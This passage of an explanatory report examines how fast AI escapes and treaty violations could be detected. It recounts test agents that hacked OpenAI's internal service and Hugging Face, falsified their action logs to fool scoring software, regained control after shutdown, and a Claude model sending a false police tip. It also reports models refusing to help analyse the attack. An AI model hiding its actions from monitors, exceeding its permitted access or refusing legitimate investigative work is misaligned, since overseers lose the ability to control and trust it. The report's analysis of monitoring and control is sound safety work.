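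For a week, Hugging Face didn't know whom to contact about the attack, and the company that could have shut down the agents didn't know it needed to. The delay did little harm at Hugging Face because the attack there was already over. If the agents had been running from copies of the model on other people's machines, those copies could have spread throughout that week.

### Would better monitoring have been fast enough?

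OpenAI says in both its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system uses AI to read models' written reasoning and a record of their actions. At the time of the incident, OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its other internal work, but not on the tests involved.

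The claim is plausible, because the agents often discussed quite openly what they were doing. But it describes how the current system does on an attack that OpenAI has already studied. OpenAI says its researchers used hindsight from the investigation to make the monitor better at finding this type of behaviour, so it would be surprising if it missed the same attack now. It is much less certain that the monitor would catch an unfamiliar attack.

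An alarm more than a day early could have come as late as 10 July, two days after the agents regained internet access. That would have been soon enough to protect Hugging Face, but it might have been too late to stop a model that copied itself out in its first hours online.

Someone also has to act on an alarm, and on 27 June staff received one but let the test run. OpenAI has changed its rules in response, and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, responders must pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reversal of the burden of proof seems the most valuable change. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

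If everything works, the new rules would stop a dangerous run about an hour after the monitor flags it. The agents at Hugging Face took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to controlling several computer clusters, so an hour would have been quick enough to prevent most of the damage. An hour leaves little margin against a faster system, since Palisade's agents could set up a copy in about an hour once they had the weights.

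The monitors also depend on models continuing to reason in the open. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts studied contained at least one action disguised as another. The disguises they found were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out having missed better ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the investigators' transcripts differ from those logs in a way neither report explains.

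The agents were trying to fool the software that scored the test, and they seem to have made no effort to hide their reasoning. A model that wanted to deceive human investigators would have more reason to hide it. A monitor that reads models' reasoning could therefore be slowest to detect the ones most likely to attempt an escape.

People have also argued about how far OpenAI accepts blame for the earlier misses. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company for not writing "should". OpenAI did write "should" in a shorter account published the same day. The difference matters a little when estimating detection time, because the long delay was partly luck if the signals were ambiguous, but if they were clear it came from habits and procedures, which a company can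 change.

### Other incidents disclosed in 2026

The July attack prompted similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI also acknowledged incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular, which it said were separate from the attack on Hugging Face (Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* tracks these updates). None of the disclosures is a confirmed case of a model's weights escaping.

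Anthropic reported in October that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during its tests and internal work. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police filed it as spam, and Anthropic found and reported the problem about two months later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic considered the overall impact of the incidents minimal, but stopped giving models live internet access in its internal tests.

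A stray web form is much harder to spot than a model's weights leaving a building, so two months is not an estimate of how long Anthropic would take to notice an escape. But the case shows that a model can act outside its bounds in the real world without triggering any alert at its developer. Anthropic had been similarly slow to notice in April, when outsiders could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

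In these cases, people generally took days or months to notice the problem, then hours to take the first step to stop it once somebody had decided to act. A developer would therefore gain more from earlier detection and firmer rules for acting on it than from a faster off switch. The exception would be a system that spreads so quickly that hours matter, which did not happen in any of these cases.

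### The security industry's "breakout time"

Computer security specialists already use "breakout time" to mean something different. CrowdStrike, a security company that advised OpenAI after the July attack, defines it as the time between an intruder's first access to one machine and their move to another on the same network. For criminal groups in 2024, CrowdStrike put the average at 48 minutes and the fastest case at 51 seconds.

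This measure is useful as a rough deadline for defenders, because an intruder confined to a single machine is much easier to remove than one who has spread through the network. But unlike nuclear breakout time, it stops near the beginning of the effort. An intruder who has completed a CrowdStrike breakout has only begun to explore and may never find anything worth stealing, so 48 minutes isn't an estimate of how long it takes to steal a model's weights, let alone how long an AI would take to escape.

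The agents at Hugging Face were not especially fast by this standard. They first ran commands on one of its machines at 16:07 on 11 July. By 19:53, according to noze, they had full control of a machine and were spreading across eleven machines. That took under four hours, which is longer than the average for criminals in CrowdStrike's figures. The comparison is loose, since the agents might have first moved to another machine well before 19:53. But it gives some reason to doubt that they succeeded through sheer speed, and their numbers and persistence probably mattered more.

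The industry's other common measure is dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported a median of 11 days for the cases it investigated in 2024. OpenAI's agents had administrator control of the internal service for nine days before staff recognised the compromise on 5 July. The agents seized control again on 13 July, and another six days passed before the alert. Hugging Face noticed its intruders in two and a half days. Neither company was unusually slow compared with ordinary companies dealing with human intruders.

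The median is only mildly comforting because it leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, and RAND's warning about undetected intruders suggests there are many. It also mixes thefts with ransom attacks, in which the criminals announce themselves to get paid. A model trying to stay hidden would act more like a spy than an extortionist, so its dwell time could be far longer than the median.

Both figures are also from 2024, and they describe attacks led by people. Someone planning for an AI escape could reasonably infer from them that an intruder can start moving within minutes and usually goes unnoticed for days. If both held for a model trying to escape, the timing condition would fail by a wide margin unless the weights took days to remove. This is the main argument for limiting outgoing data, as Anthropic does.

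### Who can switch off what

While a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can end an incident without anyone's permission. OpenAI still needed some time to do so. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first shutdown. During those hours, agents gained full control of one of the underlying machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. (Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent finished the task it had originally been set.)

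The first shutdown also left other versions of the model running. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, shut down the experimental model's family by 23 July and secured its weights. On 29 July it found one more version that it had missed and shut that down too. This version was getting little use, and OpenAI describes nothing alarming about it. But a company that took ten days to find every running version of a model on its own systems would presumably have much more trouble finding copies elsewhere.

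Switching off the agents did not remove the keys and code they had stored, either. On 19 July, agents running a different experimental model found these and used them to regain administrator control. OpenAI eventually rebuilt the affected computers and databases. Anyone responding to an AI incident therefore has to remove both the model and anything it left behind that others could use, and the second job may take longer.

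OpenAI could not do any of this at Hugging Face, which had to fix its own flaws, rebuild its machines and cancel its credentials. The agents had also used an account at another storage company and somebody's application on a cloud service called Modal, so OpenAI needed outsiders' cooperation to clear up files there. All of them had good reasons to help, and they were legitimate businesses that OpenAI could telephone. Leike was worried about cases in which the people who control the computers are slow to answer or refuse.

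Refusals by commercial AI models could also slow down any victim's investigation. Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the leading commercial models refused because their safety rules treated analysing an attack much like carrying one out. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and did in hours what it said would normally take days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Developers could also fix the problem by giving trusted investigators a version that doesn't refuse.

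OpenAI's published emergency plan mostly covers its own systems. OpenAI will define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part, and who can pause a test or approve restarting it. It is also building tools to halt every run of a given type across the company. These measures fit what went wrong in July. The published plan includes notifying those affected, but does not explain what else OpenAI would do if copies of a model were running on computers it had no right to access.

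RAND considered that situation in 2025, in a study of last resorts against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. It looked at shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing specialised software to hunt the AI down. RAND found that governments could not count on any of them to work. The first two would also do terrible damage to the people they were meant to protect, and the hunting software might become difficult to control.

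The study considered an extreme case, in which copies had already spread worldwide. In the early stages of an escape, when there might be only one copy on a rented server, cloud companies could close accounts and owners could wipe their machines. But the study still supports choosing a cautious end point for escape time. If nobody has a good way to remove copies once they are widespread, most of the useful response has to come before the first copy is running outside the developer's control, or very soon after.

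### How alarming was the July attack?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators for METR, thought the attack was very alarming. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra compared it with the cheating known to researchers six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing a test or peeking at an answer file. By July, more than a thousand agents were working together for days on ambitious plans to cheat, and some sacrificed their own tasks to help others. Based on that comparison, Cotra felt the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

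Cotra worries about a future hidden deployment, in which agents keep running on a developer's own computers without its knowledge. Cotra expected leading models to be capable of this within about six months, by roughly the end of February 2027. Such agents might then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models while the company handed them more and more of its work, but the six-month estimate does not cover these later steps. Cotra doubted that there would be another warning as clear as this one, because later agents might hide their tracks better.

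"More than halfway" is hard to assess, since nobody knows how much progress is needed in total or whether the rest will be much harder. The argument about hiding is stronger. The agents showed that they could falsify records, and they did so to get past the scoring software, which they thought was the obstacle to a good score. Nothing about this skill would stop a later model from using it to deceive people.

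A hidden deployment would also complicate any estimate of escape time. The escape would never formally be complete, because the weights would stay on the developer's premises and the developer could in principle switch the agents off at any moment. In practice, though, a developer can't switch off agents it doesn't know are running. Estimates that measure the time from an unauthorised step to an outside copy could therefore miss this danger.

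OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", but interprets it more cautiously. Its technical report describes an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT.

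This is good evidence that ordinary customers were not in similar danger. It is less reassuring about escape, because a developer's most capable and least restricted models are usually the ones it is still testing. The word "outlier" also describes the July incident better than the one in May. The agents in May were doing ordinary training tasks, such as completing a spreadsheet whose source files they couldn't open, when they began probing the internal service and leaving each other notes. Broken tasks and persistent models are common enough in AI development that they will probably coincide again.

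Schneier, a security expert, saw the attack as a familiar kind of human failure. He compared it to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped its author's control and spread across the early internet, and asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI. This rightly puts the responsibility on the company, and it is compatible with Cotra's view of the technology, because a careless laboratory is more dangerous if its technology has become more capable.

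The strongest reason for caution is that, as far as the published accounts show, the agents were trying to get a better test score, and some refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical. None of the accounts describes an attempt to copy a model's weights. The incident therefore provides real figures for detection and response, but not for how long these agents would have taken to escape if they had tried.

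## Does a margin last as AI improves?

A one-hour response like OpenAI's may be fast enough for the models of 2026 but too slow for the next ones. Agreements between governments have a similar problem on a scale of months. That problem can get worse even if nobody builds a better model, because a country that waits before cheating will have more chips when it starts.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a worked example of this in November 2026. Most of its numbers are assumptions, but each step is explicit, so readers can see which assumptions matter.

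### A pause that gets riskier

In the example, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower. Both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while safety research continues, and the gap stays the same as long as both comply. If the follower secretly resumes work, it will eventually reach the level at which the leader stopped. Gan calls the time this takes the catch-up time. It is a kind of breakout time that ends when the follower matches the leader.

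At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice as long as the lead. Ideas that spread from the leader account for 81 percent of its progress at first, and its own research accounts for the rest. But the ideas close only about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own much slower research.

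The leader stays ahead if:

detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time

This is the timing condition without a margin. The implementation delay is the time the leader needs to restart its own programme after discovering the cheating. (The leader also stays ahead if the pause was due to end before the follower could catch up.)

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that doubling the speed of research takes four times the computing power, so the speed of research from any given starting point doubles every year. If the follower waits longer before cheating, it starts with the same models but improves them faster. The last column below is for the case where inspectors discover the cheating after ten months and the leader can restart immediately.

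| When cheating starts | Catch-up time | Result of a response after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | In time, with two months to spare |
| Month 6 | 10.25 months | In time, with about a week to spare |
| Month 12 | 8.61 months | About six weeks too late |
| Month 18 | 7.10 months | Nearly three months too late |
| Month 24 | 5.74 months | More than four months too late |

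By month 12, the same inspectors, working just as fast, would discover the cheating too late. Nobody has broken the agreement before then, and the gap between the two countries' models is the same as it was on the first day. Inspectors who only tested the models would see no sign that anything had changed.

The two-to-three-year margin targeted in the September 2026 proposal would shrink in the same way if governments never adjusted the limits. If research speed doubled every year, work that would take a secret team two years if it started today would take about 16 months if it started a year from now. Gan's example also leaves out new training methods, which researchers might discover or leak during a pause. These would presumably make the margin shrink faster.

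### How much monitoring is worth buying

The second half of Gan's model asks whether the two governments would still want the agreement as the window shrinks. It gives each outcome a value in arbitrary units. For either country, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, an open race is worth 1.0, and cheating without a timely discovery is worth 3.2. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race. The average value of cheating therefore depends on p, the chance of timely discovery:

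value of cheating = 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

The expected value of cheating equals 2.5, the value of complying, when the chance of discovery, p, is about 0.32. This fairly low chance is enough to deter cheating because a country that cheats successfully ends up only 0.7 better off than if it had complied, while one that is discovered ends up 1.5 worse off.

Inspectors must have that 32 percent chance of finding a violation within the catch-up time. At the start of the pause, the catch-up time is 12 months, so they can take 31 months on average to find a violation. By month 24, the catch-up time is less than half as long, and the average must fall to 15 months. That requires more than twice as much monitoring, and in the model the cost rises in proportion.

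Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains by cooperating. At the price Gan assumes, the cost of monitoring reaches that limit when catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. This happens at month 18.9, just over halfway through the planned pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

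If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and the agreement would last until month 31.8. By then, too little of the pause would remain for a cheater to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the critical window would be almost 14 months. That is longer than the catch-up time on the first day, so the agreement could never begin.

### Deterrence is not prevention

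When monitoring is just strong enough to deter cheating, a follower that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. The agreement therefore depends on the follower's government concluding that cheating isn't worth the risk. If its leaders misjudge the odds, or care more about getting ahead than they do in the model, inspections probably won't stop them in time.

Gan also gives a formula for the monitoring needed to keep the chance of success below a chosen level. To keep that chance below 10 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need about six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, which is more than three times what either country would pay for in the example. So an agreement that both governments have good reason to keep could still give poor protection against a government that breaks it.

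This difference would matter even more for an AI system trying to escape. In the model, both governments have something to lose if the agreement fails, and there is no particular reason to think that a 32 percent chance of discovery would deter an AI system in the same way. A developer would want to know its chance of stopping an attempt, which is the harder standard to meet.

Copying weights takes few chips, so the growth in computing power that shrinks the window here would have little effect on escape time. If developers did stop improving their models, escape time might stay fairly steady while development time kept shrinking.

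### How far to trust month 18.9

Gan says that the numbers are illustrative and that no evidence guides the values each country places on survival and control. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them as judgements, so agreement between Gan's results and that group's plans is not independent evidence for either.

If AI took 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field, the result would change little, and the agreement would last until month 19.1. The assumed danger of an open race matters much more. The example gives such a race a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but the scenario it is based on uses 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to respond would not be believable until about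 month 6, after safety research had made a race less dangerous. The agreement's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits from about month 10.

The choice of end point is also open to question. Gan treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive win for the follower. But in the same example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months and then restarted would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6. A follower's secret project is dangerous in this model only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a country could use it to disable its rival.

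In the model, catch-up time falls whenever the gap stays fixed and the follower's research capacity keeps growing. This result depends on far fewer assumptions than the month 18.9 figure, so a negotiator should take it seriously and treat month 18.9 as an example of the arithmetic.

### Plan A and the chips it leaves in place

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI improve under close supervision until it matches top human experts, pause there in 2035, and restart in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. A government that hid the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to build AI that gave it a decisive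 advantage.

By that estimate, breakout time for a hidden project is about twice the length of the pause. But one reason Astral Codex Ten gives for not pausing too long is that better chips and training methods would eventually let almost anyone hide enough computers to train a dangerous model.

The plan also includes something close to an escape time. The supervised data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search everyone entering or leaving for storage devices. This is a design goal, and nobody has built or tested it at that scale. It is still a useful comparison with the deal itself, because more chips elsewhere would not speed up the connection.

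The larger threat to Plan A's margin comes from the chips that inspectors can see. The plan restricts new training methods but lets both countries build far more data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a research group sympathetic to the plan objects that all this computing power would be available to anyone who wanted to race if the deal collapsed. It starts from the AI Futures Project's own estimates. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes AI progress about five times faster:

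| If the deal breaks down in | Growth in computing power | Speed of progress afterwards | A year of progress would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times faster | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times faster | Less than a day |

Banned training methods would add to this overhang, as they would under a cap on perplexity, but here they would be public because companies would have to publish their discoveries. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try, so each would have more reason to fear that another was about to move first.

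The last column of the table is probably too extreme. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps, such as waiting for the result of a week-long experiment, take the same amount of time however many chips a team has. Still, even a tenth of the speed-up predicted for 2040 would compress a year of progress into about six days, which is far too short for any response that requires negotiation.

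These figures don't fit directly into Gan's example, where computing power grows fourfold a year throughout the pause. In Plan A it grows about fivefold a year until 2033 but only about 25 to 100 percent a year from 2034, so the window should shrink more slowly during the pause. But Forethought notes that under Plan A the United States goes from having ten times as much computing power as China to having less than twice as much. In Gan's model, a follower with as many chips as the leader needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, compared with 12 months in the main example.

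### The threat to destroy the data centres

Plan A relies on a threat to destroy most of the world's AI computing if the deal breaks. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, where the US could easily attack them. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them encrypted permission. If the deal broke down, both countries would be left with a small reserve of computing, in roughly the proportions they had before the deal. If this worked, it would restore much of the breakout time lost as the chips accumulated.

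Forethought doubts it would. The other side might take several days to detect a violation, and a fast enough project could finish by then. The cheating country might also have disabled the permission system in advance, or might send troops to defend its data centres.

Its strongest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, a country doesn't attack because it expects an attack in return. The same reasoning would lead China to leave American data centres standing, since it would lose its own if it destroyed them. China would also lose the larger share of the world's computing power it had gained from the deal. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would have to destroy chip factories and automated industry too, which by then could be most of the physical economy. A president or party secretary who had not negotiated the deal might well refuse to carry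 out the threat.

Gan's model raises a similar difficulty. A threat to respond deters cheating only if the wronged country would be better off carrying it out. In the model, that country responds only by restarting research, but it would lose much more by destroying its own data centres.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman worries about the opposite failure, that someone would carry out the threat by mistake. Nuclear forces can be fairly stable because some weapons would survive a first strike. Data centres that a rival can easily destroy would not, so a government that feared an attack might feel pressure to act first or respond to a false alarm. Both criticisms can be right, since a government could be too slow after a real violation and too quick in an unrelated crisis.

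Forethought's author raised the problem with the AI Futures Project in comments on a draft before it published, and says this is why the threat of destruction is so central to the plan. Letting chips accumulate also has a serious advantage, as Forethought agrees. Developers with plenty of computing power can make AI more capable by running large models that reason in readable text, but without it they would need cleverer methods whose reasoning people might not be able to follow.

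In a discussion under Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team wrote that the team's best guess is about a 10 percent chance that a secret project matches top human experts undetected before 2040. The team puts the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades by then at about 50 percent. The reply was to a different objection, but the second figure supports Forethought's case, because if the deal is that likely to break down, the speed of the race that follows matters more than the hidden chips.

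How much more dangerous a failed Plan A could be than no plan depends on what would have happened without a deal. Forethought accepts that if uncontrolled AI progress were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10 percent, partly because a chip shortage would have kept progress slow, a failed Plan A could be much more dangerous.

### Ways to keep a margin

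The most direct remedy is to limit the growth of computing power. That growth is the only reason the window shrinks in Gan's model, so an agreement that held each country's research capacity constant would also hold catch-up time constant. Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new chips and chip factories, while allowing slow, supervised progress in training methods. If this approach proved unsafe, governments could allow more chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy valuable existing data centres. The drawback is that training methods leak to secret projects much more easily than chips do.

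Protecting ideas would help with that and also give the leader more time. Halving the rate at which ideas reach the follower lengthens Gan's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Plan A would instead make research public, accepting more leakage so that outsiders can check whether companies' work is safe.

The table shows how other changes affect the length of the agreement in Gan's example.

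| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader needs one month to respond | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs half as much, but the leader needs two months to respond | 25.4 |
| The follower also does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
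| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never begins |

Governments could also schedule reviews to recalculate the window and tighten the rules. To keep one month in reserve in Gan's example, they could allow at most 11 months for detection and response at the start, about seven and a half after a year, and less than five after two years. The Iran agreement's 30-day dispute procedure had no such adjustment.

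A pause could also be set to end before a cheating follower could catch up. In the example, a pause of less than 12 months would keep the leader ahead even if nobody detected the cheating. Governments could then renew the pause, but a second one starting at month 12 would have to be shorter than 8.6 months. Renewal would also be risky because a follower that had secretly cheated throughout the first pause would begin the second almost level with the leader. Gan does not model renewals, so it is unclear how much they would help.

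A faster response helps an unusual amount, because each month the leader needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. Governments could save some of that time with little effort by deciding in advance what counts as a violation and who can act on one, as OpenAI is doing for its own tests.

Forethought goes much further and suggests giving highly reliable AI systems authority to bomb a cheating country's data centres without human approval. That would remove the delay and the temptation to back down, but it would make Friedman's false alarm far more dangerous. This problem doesn't arise in Gan's model, which treats every reported violation as real. Withholding the messages that keep a rival's chips running seems a better candidate for an automatic response. It might fail if the rival had tampered with its chips, but a government that had made a mistake could turn the chips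 back on.

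## What inspectors could check

An agreement between governments needs someone to find violations in time. Inspectors could count a country's chips and check what its researchers were working on, which would help other governments estimate its development time. Escape time depends on factors such as how a developer guards its weights and how fast its staff react to an alarm, which outsiders can check only from inside the company. Inspections of countries' chips and research have mostly only been proposed. In the autumn of 2026, a few outside evaluators began something like inspections inside companies, on terms they had to agree with those companies.

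### Finding and watching the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if both governments really wanted an agreement. The first step would be to locate the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. This would require permission to enter but no new technology. Later, inspectors could estimate roughly where each chip is by timing its replies to servers around the world, since a quick reply can't have come from far away. That would be less intrusive, but its reliability would depend on the security of the secret key each chip uses to identify itself.

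Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips and developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Under one method, the owner keeps a register of every job, and inspectors re-run a sample in a data centre that both sides trust. The owner complies if:

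unexplained chip-hours < chip-hours needed for a prohibited training run

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and inspectors can account for 95 percent of their time. About 360,000 chip-hours a month remain unexplained. If a prohibited run needs a million chip-hours, one month's gap is too small, but three months' worth would be enough. Small losses accumulate in the same way in nuclear material accounting.

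A cruder method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a model's written answers but not the constant exchange of data that a large training run requires. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see code. The slow link would also slow the removal of a model's weights, so this is one of the few measures that could lengthen both development time and escape time.

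MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first, with fewer visits once the chips had built-in tamper-resistant monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Police and intelligence agencies would look for hidden clusters, and the United States and China would each keep their own means of checking compliance.

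### Research that needs only a few chips

A limit of 16 chips would stop a large training run but not all useful research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually need more chips and be easier to notice.

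Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with restrictions on research. Eight are for secret projects, twelve for known AI organisations, five for the use of declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be best at finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could copy that scheme and offer asylum to an informant's family.

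At known companies, an AI system could read all the code and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors never saw trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the system.

Inspectors could also review training code at large, monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods. This could catch a secret team that invented a method on a few hidden chips but needed more computing power to train the final model. It wouldn't work against a government whose hidden data centre was big enough for both the research and the training, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

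The table combines the two studies' views on what is ready.

| Mechanism | Ready? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips | Yes, given access | Misses undeclared sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Yes | Someone has to talk or leave traces |
| Signed statements from several employees | Yes | Weak against a competent cheat |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Nearly, with small changes to existing technology | Needs physical access and monitoring |
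| A secure processor attached to each chip | One version could take under two years | Owners would have to fit it to existing chips |
| Chips that report their own location | No | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | No | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Confirming what data trained a model | No | Needs more research |

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought the great majority of their methods needed years of research. Progress since then seems to have been slow. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that government and industry build prototypes, shared test sites and a first fully verifiable data centre.

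Some methods that are ready now may also become less effective. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. A secret project currently needs some of them, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, the project will need mainly chips, and inspectors would then depend more on chip monitoring, which isn't ready.

### The nuclear record

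*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how governments checked compliance with three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used system of checks had no known major failure and caught the few known attempts at a serious violation. Earlier, weaker systems did fail, including the IAEA's original inspections, which concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened the rules after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite those inspections.

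This is a good record, but a short list of known attempts is not a strong test, and it omits any violation that nobody discovered. The IAEA also relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, so inspectors deserve only part of the credit.

Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI training could be reduced to ones that governments had managed before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which is at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting data centres might cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. But the conclusion depends on someone first developing secure, affordable monitoring for chips, and it applies only to training that uses thousands of them.

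Baker also recommended starting with an incomplete system, because all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. This is politically sensible, but early weaknesses could do more harm with AI. The secret nuclear programmes that inspectors missed all ended, or came to light, before they produced a weapon. A secret AI project might move too fast for governments to learn from such mistakes.

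### Access that reassures and exposes

Baker treats secrecy as a problem that better technology could largely solve, but Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks such technology could also make the problem worse. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could help tell a test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a seismologist's judgment, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

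Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. A single data centre may serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so an inspector checking one run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. As AI improves, it will be able to extract more secrets from the same records, even years after they were collected.

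Daley expects a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts access, leaving doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Iran expressed a more direct form of this fear in November 2026, when it objected that inspectors' findings might guide further attacks.

The proposed remedy is "filterability". Monitoring equipment would reveal little beyond whether a country had kept the rule, and the inspected country could check what the equipment had collected. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this could work against a hostile state, and suggests that experts from both countries test equipment together before negotiations begin. Similar work for the nuclear test ban took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

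Daley argues that timing matters as much as access. If inspectors discover a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery "provides information, not a warning". Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, quick procedures for challenging a suspect run, and penalties agreed in advance. Daley is right about prevention, but a late discovery could still have some value if the prospect of being caught and punished deterred a government from cheating.

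The last stages of an AI escape might take only hours, so a visiting inspector would almost certainly arrive too late. The developer has to catch the attempt, so the useful job for outside inspectors is to check whether the developer is able to do that.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that much of the risk depends on the company, for example on whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Evaluators need to work inside the company to check these things.

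Anthropic was the first to agree, and gave METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 15 October 2026). The METR team received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

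A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. The table draws on the companies' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

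| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
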